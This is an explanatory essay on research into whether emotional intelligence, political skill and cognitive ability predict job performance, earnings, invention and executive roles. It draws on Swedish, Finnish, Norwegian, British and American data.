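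A gain can also appear where none exists if researchers measure the older traits badly. Suppose emotional intelligence has no effect of its own and only reflects personality, which correlates at 0.4 with performance and at 0.7 with emotional intelligence. Emotional intelligence then correlates at 0.28 with performance, but it adds nothing once personality is measured perfectly. If researchers instead use a short personality questionnaire with a reliability of 0.5, personality's correlations drop to 0.28 and 0.49, and emotional intelligence appears to explain an extra 2.6% of the variance in performance. The false gain in this invented example is several times the published gain for ability tests. The critics complain that researchers in this field use very short personality questionnaires, some with as few as ten items.

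### Why mixed measures seemed to predict so well

Mixed measures seemed to improve predictions far more. They added 14% to the variance explained by GMA and personality in Joseph and Newman's 2010 meta-analysis, and 7% in O'Boyle and colleagues' meta-analysis. Yet most items in mixed measures have little to do with emotions. Joseph and Newman faced an awkward choice between tests of emotional skill that hardly improved predictions and more predictive questionnaires that measured something unclear.

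Joseph, Jin and colleagues (2015) looked for the reason in *Why Does Self-Reported Emotional Intelligence Predict Job Performance?* They suspected that test developers had built mixed measures by borrowing items from many established questionnaires and putting them under a new name. They tested whether seven other measures could reproduce people's scores on mixed measures: ability-based emotional intelligence, GMA, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, self-efficacy (confidence that one can do what one sets out to do) and people's ratings of their own job performance. The multiple correlation was 0.79, so the seven explained about 62% of the variance in mixed scores.

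Joseph and colleagues also updated the correlation between mixed measures of emotional intelligence and supervisors' ratings of performance, from 0.47 to 0.29. A correlation of 0.29 corresponds to only 8% of the variance before any controls, so it is hard to see how the earlier gain of 14% could survive. When they held the seven other measures constant, the coefficient for mixed emotional intelligence was −0.02, effectively zero.

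The supporters object to two of the seven controls. They argue that using workers' ratings of their own performance to predict their supervisors' ratings is close to predicting performance from performance, and that self-efficacy raises a similar problem. But Joseph and colleagues included the controls to find out why mixed questionnaires predict performance. The objection would hold if they had wanted to test whether such a questionnaire can improve on an intelligence test and a personality test. The questionnaires seem to predict performance because people answering them rate, among other things, how good they are at their jobs. An employer might find those ratings useful in a survey of existing staff, but they are less useful in hiring, when every applicant has a reason to claim to be good at the job.

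The same analysis found more support for ability tests. Their coefficient was 0.19, about the same as extraversion's 0.21 and more than half of conscientiousness's 0.34. The supporters count this as strong evidence. The critics point out that it reverses the conclusions of 2010, when mixed measures predicted performance and ability tests barely did. They attribute the confusion mainly to earlier studies that counted students' course marks or hockey players' results as job performance. A result that changes this much between analyses of overlapping data deserves little confidence in either direction. *Emotional intelligence and job performance*, a 2021 meta-analysis, covered 99 correlations from 17,889 people and reported a validity of 0.45, with self-rated abilities predicting performance best. That figure does not show how much emotional intelligence adds to GMA in predicting performance.

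Part of the disagreement is about statistics. Supporters often cite relative weights, which divide the explained variance among the predictors and give each a share of any overlap. By this measure, self-rated emotional intelligence accounted for 25% of the explained variance in job satisfaction in one pooled study, but the critics calculate that adding it to the other predictors raised the variance explained by only 2.1 percentage points.

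They illustrate the difference with four invented predictors that correlate at 0.3 with each other and at 0.2 with an outcome, and together explain 8.4% of its variance. A fifth predictor that is the sum of the four can't add anything, but it receives the largest relative weight of the five. The supporters reply that such a sum might reflect a real common cause, as GMA may do for cognitive tests. That is possible, but the sum still wouldn't explain any success that the first four predictors leave unexplained.

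Pooling different questionnaires can also hide their overlap with personality. In another of the critics' examples, one questionnaire mainly reflects emotional stability and another mainly reflects agreeableness, and three personality traits explain half the variance in each. If a meta-analyst averages the two questionnaires' correlations before doing the calculation, the same traits seem to explain only 32%, which makes emotional intelligence look more distinct from personality than either questionnaire is.

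### Where emotional skill may matter more

The gain could be small on average but large for some workers. The abstract of Joseph and Newman's 2010 meta-analysis, *Emotional Intelligence*, reports that higher scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence predict better performance in jobs with high emotional labour, where workers such as nurses and flight attendants have to manage their feelings. In those jobs, the gain beyond GMA and personality was 1.5%, compared with 0.2% overall. In jobs with little emotional labour, higher scores went with worse performance.

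Intelligence may also change the value of emotional skill. Côté and Miners (2006), in *Emotional intelligence, cognitive intelligence, and job performance*, proposed that workers can use either one to make up for low levels of the other. They tested employees on both and asked supervisors to rate the employees' job performance. As their model predicted, the link between emotional intelligence and task performance was stronger among employees with lower cognitive scores. The same was true of voluntary behaviour that helps the organisation, but not of help given to individual colleagues.

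To test for this pattern, researchers add a product term to the prediction:

performance = a + bG + cE + dGE,

where G is cognitive ability and E is emotional intelligence, both in SDs from the mean. One extra SD of emotional intelligence is then worth c + dG. Suppose c is 0.15 and d is −0.10. For someone one SD below average in cognitive ability, an extra SD of emotional intelligence raises performance by 0.25 SD. For someone one SD above average it raises performance by only 0.05 SD. An analysis without the product term would find 0.15 and miss the difference.

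This pattern is the reverse of Deming's model, in which more intelligent workers gain more from social skill because they have more to trade. Some workplace evidence supports Deming's model. Ferris, Witt and Hochwarter (2001) found that among software engineers, social skill went with better performance mainly for those with high general mental ability, and with higher pay only for the more intelligent engineers. Both results could be right if the tasks differ. A shy analyst can do well on intelligence alone, while a brilliant consultant who can't talk to clients may never get to use her ideas. But rating scales can also create the compensating pattern by accident. If supervisors already give their most intelligent staff nearly the top mark, emotional skill can barely raise it.

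Studies of pay are scarcer than studies of ratings. *Evidence that emotional intelligence is related to job performance* (2006) used an ability test in the finance department of a large American insurance company and found that higher scorers received bigger merit increases and held higher rank. Most of the associations between test scores and the outcomes examined remained after controlling for age, education and other predictors one at a time, though this is a weaker test than controlling for them all together. The study also had only 44 participants, and in a sample that small a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant, so any significant result will tend to exaggerate the true effect.

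### Leaders who rate themselves

Emotional skill should be especially useful to leaders, since they work through other people. Most of the research concerns transformational leadership, a style in which leaders mentor their followers, challenge them and inspire them with a common purpose. Harms and Credé combined 62 samples with 7,145 leaders and separated the studies by whether the ratings of emotional intelligence and leadership came from the same source. In most of the same-source studies, leaders rated themselves on both. In the others, subordinates or colleagues usually rated the leadership. The table gives the corrected correlations.

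| Measure of emotional intelligence | Same source for both | Different sources |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Questionnaires | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Ability tests | 0.24 | 0.05 |

When someone else judges the leadership, the correlation for all measures drops from 0.56 to 0.12, and the share of variance explained drops from 31% to 1.4%, far below 90%.

When leaders fill in two questionnaires about themselves, the scores can correlate even if the questionnaires measure unrelated things. Suppose 40% of the variance in each score comes from how favourably leaders like to describe themselves. The scores will then correlate at 0.4. If a subordinate fills in one of the questionnaires instead, the leader's self-regard affects only the other, and the correlation disappears.

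The figures from different sources may be somewhat too low, because subordinates see only part of what a leader does. Leaders' ratings of their own leadership correlated at just 0.14 with other people's ratings, though only four samples had data on this. Harms and Credé point out that raters who disagree may each notice something real, since subordinates tend to judge a leader's character while superiors look at technical competence and results. The figure of 0.05 for ability tests comes from only 441 leaders, so the true correlation could easily be 0.1, but it is very unlikely to be large.

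A more recent meta-analysis, *Emotional Intelligence and Transformational Leadership* (2022), proposes that emotional intelligence helps explain why women are rated slightly higher than men on this kind of leadership. This fits women's higher scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence. But if those scores correlate at only 0.05 with other people's ratings of leadership, a half-SD advantage on the test would raise the ratings by less than 0.03 SD.

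The argument over what would count as proof began before Harms and Credé's study. In 2009 Antonakis debated two defenders of emotional intelligence, Ashkanasy and Dasborough, in *Does Leadership Need Emotional Intelligence?* He asked for studies of practising leaders in which one source rates the leadership and another supplies the leaders' traits. The samples should be large enough, and the analysis should control for a full measure of intelligence and all of the Big Five. He knew of no study that met these conditions and found a useful effect. In a second exchange thirteen years later, the critics still knew of none. They calculated that it takes at least 462 people to reliably detect a correlation of 0.13, and 3,137 to detect one of 0.05. The studies that the supporters had singled out from leading journals were all too small by this standard.

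Antonakis also doubts that leaders need a special emotional ability. People learn from experience that a distraught follower needs kindness and that an insult will make things worse. He thinks they learn such rules like any others, and that intelligent people learn them faster. Too much sensitivity might even be harmful, an idea he calls the curse of emotion. A manager who feels every employee's distress may put off closing a failing branch until the whole firm is in trouble. This is plausible, and both sides in 2022 wanted more research on it. But his argument assumes that general intelligence covers noticing in time that someone is upset, which is a different skill from knowing the right response.

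Supporters cite a pooled correlation of 0.41 between leaders' emotional intelligence and their followers' performance. Their best reply to critics is that nobody has pooled comparable figures for leaders' general intelligence. Without those figures, no one can calculate how much emotional intelligence adds. One meta-analysis filled a similar gap by substituting the correlation between employees' own intelligence and job satisfaction for the one between leaders' intelligence and followers' satisfaction. The critics rightly reject this, because there is no reason to expect the two correlations to be equal. The added value for leaders is therefore unknown, and the lack of data is not evidence that it is large.

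### Political skill

Organisational psychologists use the term political skill for reading people at work and influencing them. Someone may understand other people's feelings well and still lack the political skill to get a proposal through a committee. Ferris and his colleagues published the standard measure, the Political Skill Inventory, in 2005. People use a seven-point scale to rate how well each of its 18 statements describes them. The statements cover four areas: sensing other people's motives, putting people at ease and winning them over, building a network of useful contacts, and appearing sincere.

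*Political Skill and Work Outcomes* (Munyon, Summers and colleagues, 2015) pooled the research on political skill. People with more of it tended to perform better at their jobs, have more successful careers and have better reputations. Political skill still predicted task performance with GMA and the Big Five held constant, whereas ability measures of emotional intelligence barely did.

Political skill might do better under this formula because an inventory of social habits has little in common with a reasoning test. When the overlap (r₁₂) is near zero, the gain is about r₂². A political skill score that correlated at 0.2 with performance would then explain about 4% more of the variance whether GMA's own correlation was 0.51 or 0.22, so the dispute about GMA hardly affects the result. Overlap with personality is a bigger concern, because sociable and confident people are likely to agree with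 many of the inventory's statements, and a short personality questionnaire would remove only part of that overlap.

The inventory also relies on self-ratings, and people who think well of themselves may rate both their political skill and their careers highly. Researchers usually give it to people who already have careers. A senior manager has a wide network partly because of the post, so career success may raise the score as well as result from political skill.

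Asking supervisors to rate performance solves the problem of shared ratings, but political skill is partly skill at making a good impression on people such as supervisors. A high rating may therefore show that someone works well or only that the supervisor likes them. Sales figures or counts of completed work could separate the two. The distinction matters less for promotions, because the person who decides is often the one who was impressed.

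## Top earners and the question of a threshold

Skill at impressing superiors may decide who gets promoted among people who are all intelligent enough for the job. If so, intelligence would matter less towards the top of a career, and perhaps not at all above some level. Arguments about such a threshold often confuse how intelligent people are at each level of income with how much people earn at each level of intelligence.

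Higher intelligence can raise a person's expected income even if average intelligence stops rising with income among top earners. In an invented country, an imperfect reasoning test decides who gets the best-paid tenth of jobs, and a lottery sets the pay within that tenth. Average intelligence is therefore the same at the 91st percentile of income as at the 99th. An extra IQ point still raises anyone's expected income, because it improves their chance of getting one of those jobs.

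### Swedish men paid more than €60,000

Keuschnigg and colleagues studied the first question with Swedish registers, which record wages up to the top of the scale. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023), a lawyer's blog post, quotes their account of the sample. They began with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, and kept those who had taken the conscription test at 18 or 19 and worked throughout an 11-year period centred on the age of 40. At least 90% of each cohort enlisted in the years when these men were tested. This left 59,387 men, about one in eleven. The long period evens out good and bad years but excludes anyone who spent part of it abroad or out of work.

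Average ability rose clearly with pay through the middle of the wage scale. Above about €60,000 a year, near the 90th percentile, it levelled off at around 1 SD above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay, although they earned twice the average wage of the top 2–3%, according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works. Ability also levelled off as occupational prestige rose, but less markedly. Differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors and judges don't follow their test scores.

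Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected ability to level off among top earners, because men from well-connected families have an easier route into the best-paid jobs and because an early lucky break can lead to further advantages that have little to do with ability. Co-author Thijs Bol told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck "probably plays a major role".

The argument about luck builds on a model by Denrell and Liu (2012), which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. Each agent in the model has a fixed level of skill and goes through a series of trials in which each success makes the next more likely. Without this feedback, average skill rises in a straight line with the number of successes. With strong feedback, the agents with the most successes are on average less skilled than those with somewhat fewer. This is because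 a lucky start adds little to the total for highly skilled agents, who succeed most of the time anyway, but a lot for moderately skilled agents, who are also far more common.

For the curve to flatten, luck or family advantage has to count for more at the very top than just below it. Luck alone isn't enough, since a straight-line relation keeps rising however much luck there is. Suppose 2,000 men rank just below the top 1%. Of these, 1,800 have ordinary careers and an average IQ of 118, while 200 owe their position to a family firm or a lucky break and have an average IQ of 105. The overall average is 116.7. Now suppose the top 1% consists of 600 men with ordinary careers and an average IQ of 121, and 400 who got there through a family firm or a lucky break, again with an average of 105. The overall average drops to 114.6, even though the men in ordinary careers have a higher average IQ than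 those in ordinary careers just below the top 1%.

This explanation predicts the Swedish curve. But luck and family connections presumably also help people in other countries, so if the explanation is right, similar countries should have a plateau too.

### Finnish and Norwegian men

Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish men born between 1962 and 1974, using their average earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. Each percentile of earners contained more than 3,000 men, compared with about 590 in Sweden. Below the top tenth, the Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar. Average ability is roughly flat up to the 40th percentile of earnings and then starts to rise. In Finland it keeps rising, and the increase gets larger with each percentile.

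The rise appears in all three parts of the Finnish cognitive test, most strongly in arithmetic. It also appears in the personality test, whose scores correlate at 0.41 with the cognitive scores. The best-paid Finns therefore tend to score well above average on both tests.

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) then extended the comparison to Norway in *Steeper at the Top*, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. The peer-reviewed article appeared in the same journal as the Swedish study. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports very similar results for the two countries. Men in the top 1% of earners score on average 1 SD higher than median earners, who score about 0.5 SD higher than the bottom 1%. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) have made the code and data files available in *tervio/steeper-at-the-top* so that other researchers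 can check the calculations.

Average IQ among top earners is therefore similar in the three countries. Both studies suggest that the average man in the top 1% has an IQ somewhere near 115, though they measure from slightly different starting points. Their results differ on how the average changes across the best-paid tenth.

### What a straight line looks like by percentile

Percentiles are not evenly spaced in income. Near the middle of a normal distribution people are packed closely together, so a small difference in income moves someone past many others, while in the thin tail it takes a large difference to move up one percentile. A steepening curve therefore doesn't support the suggestion in the blog post's title that intelligence becomes more important at the top.

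The table applies the earlier rule that someone k SDs above average in income is expected to be r × k SDs above average in intelligence. Here r is 0.43, a value chosen to match Finland's top earners.

| Percentile of income | Income, in SDs above the mean | Expected IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 100.0 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 101.6 |
| 70 | 0.52 | 103.4 |
| 80 | 0.84 | 105.4 |
| 90 | 1.28 | 108.3 |
| 99 | 2.33 | 115.0 |

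Moving from the 50th to the 60th income percentile goes with a rise of 1.6 IQ points, and moving from the 90th to the 99th goes with a rise of 6.7. A plot of IQ against income percentile therefore curves upwards, although each standard deviation of income goes with the same 6.45 points.

Terviö also plotted test-score percentiles against earnings percentiles, and the curve still steepened. A straight-line relation predicts this as well. A man's test percentile is the share of other men he outscores. Among men k SDs up in income, ability has a mean of rk and a variance of 1 − r², while a randomly chosen man's ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The difference between them has a mean of rk and a variance of 2 − r². The average test percentile at that income is therefore

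Φ(rk / √(2 − r²)),

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point.

In the Finnish data, the average test percentile is 80 for men in the top 1% of earnings, 68 at the 90th percentile and 60 at the 80th. With r set to 0.43 to match the first figure, the formula predicts 66 at the 90th percentile and 60 at the 80th. The Finnish data therefore fit a straight line well in the upper half of the earnings scale.

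The value of 0.43 is higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 that is reasonable for whole populations. Averaging earnings over eleven years removes much of the random variation in yearly income, and Terviö weighted the parts of the test to predict earnings. The line also fits only the upper half of earners. A straight line would put the test scores of the bottom 1% as far below those of median earners as the scores of the top 1% are above them, but the gap at the bottom is only half as large. Terviö suspects that many men with almost no recorded earnings are ill or have moved abroad without registering it. Such men come from every level of ability, which raises the average score at the bottom. The correlation across all Finnish men must therefore be lower than 0.43.

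In the Finnish data, ability varies less among top earners than among lower-paid men. The middle half of lower-paid men spans about 1.5 SDs of ability, while the middle half of top earners spans only 0.9. If ability and income were normally distributed and related by a straight line, with r at 0.43, the middle half would span about 1.2 SDs at every income. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö similarly found that some high-scoring men earn very little, but that men with the lowest scores are almost absent from the top earners. Well-paid jobs may require a certain minimum of ability. The narrow spread at the top could also come partly from the test, because men who answer nearly all of its questions correctly can't differ much in score.

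The Swedish data depart much more clearly from a straight line. On a straight line with the same correlation, average ability would rise by about 0.58 SD between the 91st percentile of earners and the top percentile. The sampling error in an average of 590 men is only about 0.04 SD, so chance does not explain the Swedish plateau.

### Possible reasons for the Swedish result

The measure of income may be part of the explanation. The Swedish study counted wages but not dividends, so a founder who takes a small salary and large dividends would rank low. If such people are unusually clever, leaving out their dividends lowers the average score of those counted as top earners.

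Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) show in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* that capital income (interest, dividends and gains from selling assets) rises more steeply with test scores than labour earnings do. They matched the enlistment tests of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975 with tax records for 2005 to 2007. Men who scored one standard deviation higher had about 20% higher labour earnings. They report a difference of 60% for capital income, but their coefficient of 0.56 on log income corresponds to 75%. The gap between the two kinds of income remained when they compared brothers, with coefficients of 0.14 for labour earnings and 0.34 for capital income.

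However, ability accounts for about 5% of the variance in log income for both kinds of income. The slope is steeper for capital income because capital income is far more unequal. Test scores predict a man's rank in capital income only slightly better than his rank in the other kind. Bastani and colleagues also found that more able men earned higher returns on their bank deposits, homes and shares. Zagorsky's American data, by contrast, showed no clear link between IQ and wealth.

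Counting capital income might therefore raise the average score of Sweden's richest men. But leaving it out doesn't easily explain why Finland has no plateau, since Terviö left it out too. He included income from running a business, but removing it made little difference. The two countries may draw the line between wages and capital income differently. Finnish taxes give business owners a reason to turn earnings into capital income, and any difference between the countries would have to be large to flatten only Sweden's curve.

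The ceiling on the Swedish test scores can't explain the plateau either. Finland's nine-point scale has a ceiling too, and the Finnish curve steepens whether Terviö uses that scale or the finer scores behind it. Even with a ceiling, the share of men with the top score could grow. Under the straight line used above, that share would rise from about 9% at the 91st percentile of earners to 25% in the top percentile. In Finland it reaches 29%, partly because outdated cutoffs put too many men in the top category. In Sweden, according to Terviö's account of the original results, the share is flat above the 90th percentile and falls steeply above the 97th.

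Statistics Finland top-codes its earnings data, replacing every wage in the top 1% with the median of that 1%. This affected nearly 90% of the yearly wages of men in the best-paid percentile over the whole period. Top-coding mixes up the order of the highest earners, which should flatten the curve, so the steepening appears in spite of it. But Terviö's note can't show whether ability keeps rising within the top 1%, and top-coding might hide a fall there like the Swedish one. The Swedish study used uncensored wages, so it is better suited to measuring ability within that group.

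Emigration could remove the cleverest high earners from any small country, but Finland loses able people this way and still has no plateau. Clever Swedes who leave for London or California drop out of the Swedish wage records, and the requirement of eleven years in the labour market excludes even some who come back. *Decomposing Migrant Self-Selection* found that Finns who left for at least five years were much better educated and better paid than those who stayed, and that men who went beyond the Nordic countries were especially well qualified. Limiting the Finnish sample to men with complete earnings records also made little difference to the curve.

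Terviö considers it plausible that Finnish and Swedish men approached the tests differently. The Swedish results, unlike the Finnish ones, include men who never went on to serve. If future top earners in Sweden were particularly careless about the test, their average score would understate their ability. But there is no obvious reason why this would apply to the top tenth and not to the men just below them.

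Persistent Ruminator's blog post *IQ & Income* suggests that the men's ages explain the difference between the Swedish and Finnish results. It divides the Swedish results by career year and finds that the curve came closest to a plateau in the tenth year, when a man who started work at 22 is about 32. In the twentieth year, ability still rose with income. But the main Swedish result, like the Finnish one, uses earnings from around the age of 40, so age alone can't explain the difference.

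High pay in finance might also explain the plateau. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) used Swedish ability scores to test whether soaring wages in finance had attracted more talented people. They found no improvement in talent, either on average or at the top, and concluded that finance workers were capturing a growing share of profits. If many of Sweden's highest earners work in finance, their pay may have risen above what their test scores would predict. To explain the plateau, this would have to be much more common in Sweden than in Finland or Norway, and nobody seems to have compared the three countries.

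None of these reasons is convincing by itself. Luck and family background have the same problem, since they would have to matter much more in Sweden than in its neighbours. Terviö calls the difference a mystery. The Swedish plateau is probably real in the wages the study measured, but it is a poor basis for a general rule because larger samples from two similar countries don't show it.

### Earnings and inventions among high scorers

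The second question is how much people with different test scores go on to earn or achieve. If there were a threshold, earnings or achievement would stop rising with intelligence above a certain level.

In Finland, there is no sign of a threshold within the range of the test. Average earnings rise with every percentile of the cognitive score, nearly evenly from the 15th to the 90th and somewhat more steeply after that. The steepening is clearest when earnings are measured in euros, because very high incomes pull up the average.

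The share of men who became inventors also rose with every step in the score on the pattern puzzle. Aghion and colleagues (2023), whose results Terviö describes, matched the Finnish test scores with patent filings. About 7% of men with the highest score became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

As with reaching the top 1% of incomes, a modest correlation can produce a large ratio when an achievement is rare. Suppose that 1.5% of all men become inventors, and that they are the men highest in some underlying tendency to invent, which correlates at 0.3 with intelligence. The model then predicts these shares:

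| IQ | Share who become inventors |
|---|---|
| 85 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1.1% |
| 115 | 2.5% |
| 130 | 5.0% |
| 145 | 9.2% |

A man with an IQ of 145 is about eight times as likely to become an inventor as an average man. The underlying relation is linear, but most people are so far below the level needed to become an inventor that a small rise in the average brings many more of them above it.

The Finnish figures don't show that intelligence itself causes invention. High scorers are more likely to study engineering, and engineers work in jobs that lead to patents. Patent records also leave out improvements that a firm keeps secret.

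### Tests for a threshold in British and American data

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested claims that more intelligence stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of 100 or 120. They used four representative surveys from the United States and the United Kingdom, with 48,558 participants who took tests in youth, and looked at their later education, work, health and social life.

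A simple version of their comparison starts with a straight line and adds a term that lets it bend:

outcome = a + bG + cG²,

where G is the test score in SDs from the mean. If the benefits of intelligence level off, c is negative and the second equation predicts better than a straight line does. In their results, allowing for curves raised the share of variance explained by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. The few larger bends mostly failed to reappear in other surveys or at other ages. Brown and colleagues found no threshold above which higher scores stopped being beneficial, and almost no outcome for which they were harmful.

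This is strong evidence against a threshold near the middle of the scale. It is weaker evidence about very high IQs, because so few people have them. Suppose an outcome rises by 0.3 SD for each SD of intelligence up to some threshold and then stops rising altogether. The extra variance explained by an equation that includes the threshold is as follows:

| IQ at which the benefit stops | Extra variance explained | Participants above it, out of 48,558 |
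|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% | about 24,300 |
| 120 | 0.2% | about 4,400 |
| 130 | 0.05% | about 1,100 |

A complete stop at 130 would therefore add less to the variance explained than the bends that Brown and colleagues dismissed as too small to matter. The small average figure doesn't rule out such a stop, though it might still be statistically detectable in samples this large. The four surveys together would include only about 65 participants above 145, and ordinary tests measure poorly at that level.

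### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, avoids this shortage by recruiting only very able children. Children of about 12 or 13 took the SAT, which is meant for students several years older. Most of them would have had nearly perfect marks on a test for their own age, but the SAT was hard enough to spread out their scores, so researchers could compare children who were all in the top 1%.

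Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls for about twenty years. They divided the group into quarters by SAT score. The top quarter did better than the bottom quarter in doctorates, patents, income and tenured posts at leading American universities.

The top 1% in intelligence covers a wide range, starting at an IQ of about 135. In a representative sample of this group, the bottom quarter would have IQs between about 135 and 136.5, while the top quarter would average about 147. The average difference between the two quarters would be about 11 points, which is more than we would expect from the pooled studies between median earners and people at the 99th percentile of income.

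Even so, a straight-line relation predicts only a small difference in income. With a correlation of 0.23, about 13% of the bottom quarter and 17% of the top quarter would be among the best-paid 5% of the population. A study with roughly 500 people in each quarter could easily miss that gap by chance. If Wai and colleagues had found no difference in income, that would have been little evidence for or against a threshold. Differences in patents and doctorates are easier to detect if these outcomes correlate more strongly with ability than pay does, as education does in Strenze's data.

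Education might explain the patents, since abler people more often take the advanced degrees that lead to research jobs. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested this in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*. They tracked 1,586 participants for more than 25 years and grouped them by highest degree. In all three groups (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), participants with higher SAT mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Advanced degrees are therefore not the whole explanation, though high scorers may be more likely to get into leading departments, and a doctorate from one of these may offer better chances than one from elsewhere.

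*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) studied 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before they turned 13. By age 38, 44% had doctorates, many times the share in the general population.

Schools or parents had to enter children for the test, so the sample favours families who know about such programmes and value them. Many participants later took accelerated courses, and a child who learns at 12 that he has outscored most college applicants may become more ambitious. Colleges use the SAT in admissions, so people who did well on it at 13 probably also got into better universities, which could have helped their careers. Comparing quarters within the study avoids some of these problems, since everyone in it came through the same kind of search, but the top quarter may have received more encouragement than the bottom.

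Most participants also did not reach top posts, despite their very high ability. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, followed 1,650 of the earliest participants to around the age of 50. Of these, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations, and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or very large companies. Together they made up less than a tenth of the participants, though these shares are far higher than in the general population.

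## Chief executives of Swedish companies

Few of the gifted American children became top executives. Adams and colleagues instead started with Swedish executives and looked up how they had scored as teenagers. They linked the enlistment records of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to the company register. About 26,000 of these men headed a company at some time between 2004 and 2010. The sample leaves out women, banks, insurers and companies with fewer than five employees, but it includes nearly every other chief executive born in those years.

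The records contain a cognitive score, an interview score and height, all measured at age 18. The interview score is the general rating that Lindqvist and Vestman used.

### Executives beside doctors, engineers and lawyers

The table shows each group's average traits. Adams and colleagues sorted companies by total assets. SEK 10 billion was about $1.3 billion.

| Group | Men | Cognitive score | Interview score | Height (cm) |
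|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,268,176 | 5.15 | 5.09 | 179.1 |
| Chief executives, under SEK 100 million | 21,937 | 6.02 | 6.14 | 180.3 |
| Chief executives, SEK 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | 6.60 | 6.67 | 181.4 |
| Chief executives, SEK 1 to 10 billion | 672 | 6.84 | 6.93 | 181.6 |
| Chief executives, over SEK 10 billion | 148 | 7.16 | 7.36 | 183.5 |
| Doctors | 9,384 | 7.49 | 6.37 | 181.0 |
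| Engineers | 39,567 | 7.11 | 5.89 | 180.5 |
| Lawyers | 6,192 | 6.66 | 6.13 | 180.7 |
| Finance professionals | 8,823 | 6.32 | 6.21 | 180.7 |

On the IQ scale, the heads of small companies average about 107 and the heads of large ones about 116. Doctors average 118, engineers 115 and lawyers 112. The large-company average comes from only 148 men, so it could be off by a point or two. The median head of a large company scored higher on the test than 83% of Swedish men.

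The interview score separates executives from the professions much more clearly. Heads of large companies score 1.3 SDs above the average man on it, while doctors score about 0.7 SD above and engineers less than 0.5. High pay doesn't account for all of this gap. Doctors, lawyers and engineers who earn as much as the heads of large companies average between 6.8 and 6.9 on the interview, compared with 7.36 for the executives. All three of these high-earning groups score slightly higher than the executives on the cognitive test.

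Larger companies have more intelligent chief executives on average. From the smallest companies to the largest, the average score rises by more than half an SD in reasoning and vocabulary but by only a quarter of an SD in technical comprehension. Adams and colleagues see this difference as a sign that large companies want general skills, which an executive can take from one industry to another.

Chief executives of family firms score lower on the cognitive test than those of other firms. Adams and colleagues counted a company as a family firm if, for example, at least two relatives were among its owners or directors. On the test's nine-point scale, chief executives average 6.29 in non-family firms and 6.15 in family firms that hired an outsider, while founders of family firms average 5.77 and heirs 5.73. The article describes the gap between non-family firms and founders or heirs as half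 a standard deviation, but its own figures give half a point, or a little over a quarter of an SD. Much of the gap comes from differences in company size and industry. When these are similar, founders score only 0.12 SD and heirs 0.15 SD below the heads of non-family firms.

Heirs presumably score lower because families choose them from a handful of relatives. This explanation doesn't apply to founders, some of whom built successful companies with cognitive scores only modestly above average. They may have had advantages that an enlistment test doesn't measure, such as contacts or an early start in business.

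### Three traits in one score

A man can be unremarkable on each trait and still have a rare combination, so Adams and colleagues ranked men on all three at once. They weighted each trait by their estimate of how much it raises the chance of heading a company when the other two stay the same. In an average year, 1.1% of the men in the data headed one. An extra SD on the interview added 0.59 percentage points to that chance, compared with 0.31 for the cognitive test and 0.12 for height. The weights are therefore 58%, 31% and 12%. By these estimates, an extra centimetre of height raises the chance about as much as 0.9 extra IQ points.

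The median head of a small company has a higher combined score than 77% of men, and the median head of a large company has a higher score than 95%. The second figure depends somewhat on the weights, which Adams and colleagues had fitted to the executives themselves. It falls to 94% with equal weights for the interview and the cognitive test and none for height, and to 86% with equal weights for the cognitive test and height and none for the interview.

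The weights probably understate the role of intelligence in large companies, because more than four fifths of the executives ran small ones and the estimate mostly reflects them. Among men who already head a company, the cognitive and interview scores predict the company's size about equally well. The interview rating may also partly reflect intelligence.

### More than 60,000 men with equal or better traits

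Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. More than 60,000 men in the data had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. By definition, this group included half of the 148 heads of large companies, or 74 men, so a man in it had about one chance in 800 of running a large company during the seven years. That was roughly ten times the chance for Swedish men in general, which was about one in 8,600.

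Some of the others will have run a large company before 2004 or after 2010, since the youngest men were only in their twenties in 2004. But even if the true number who ever ran one were five times the number counted, more than 99% of the group would never have done so.

None of the 148 heads of large companies scored below 4 on either test. About a fifth of all men have a cognitive score that low, so a random draw of 148 would include about 30 of them. Eleven of the 148 had a cognitive score of 5, the middle of the scale, and one had a 4. Heading a large company seems to require at least about average scores on both tests, but it doesn't require high intelligence. Small companies require less, since nearly 7% of their heads had cognitive scores below 4.

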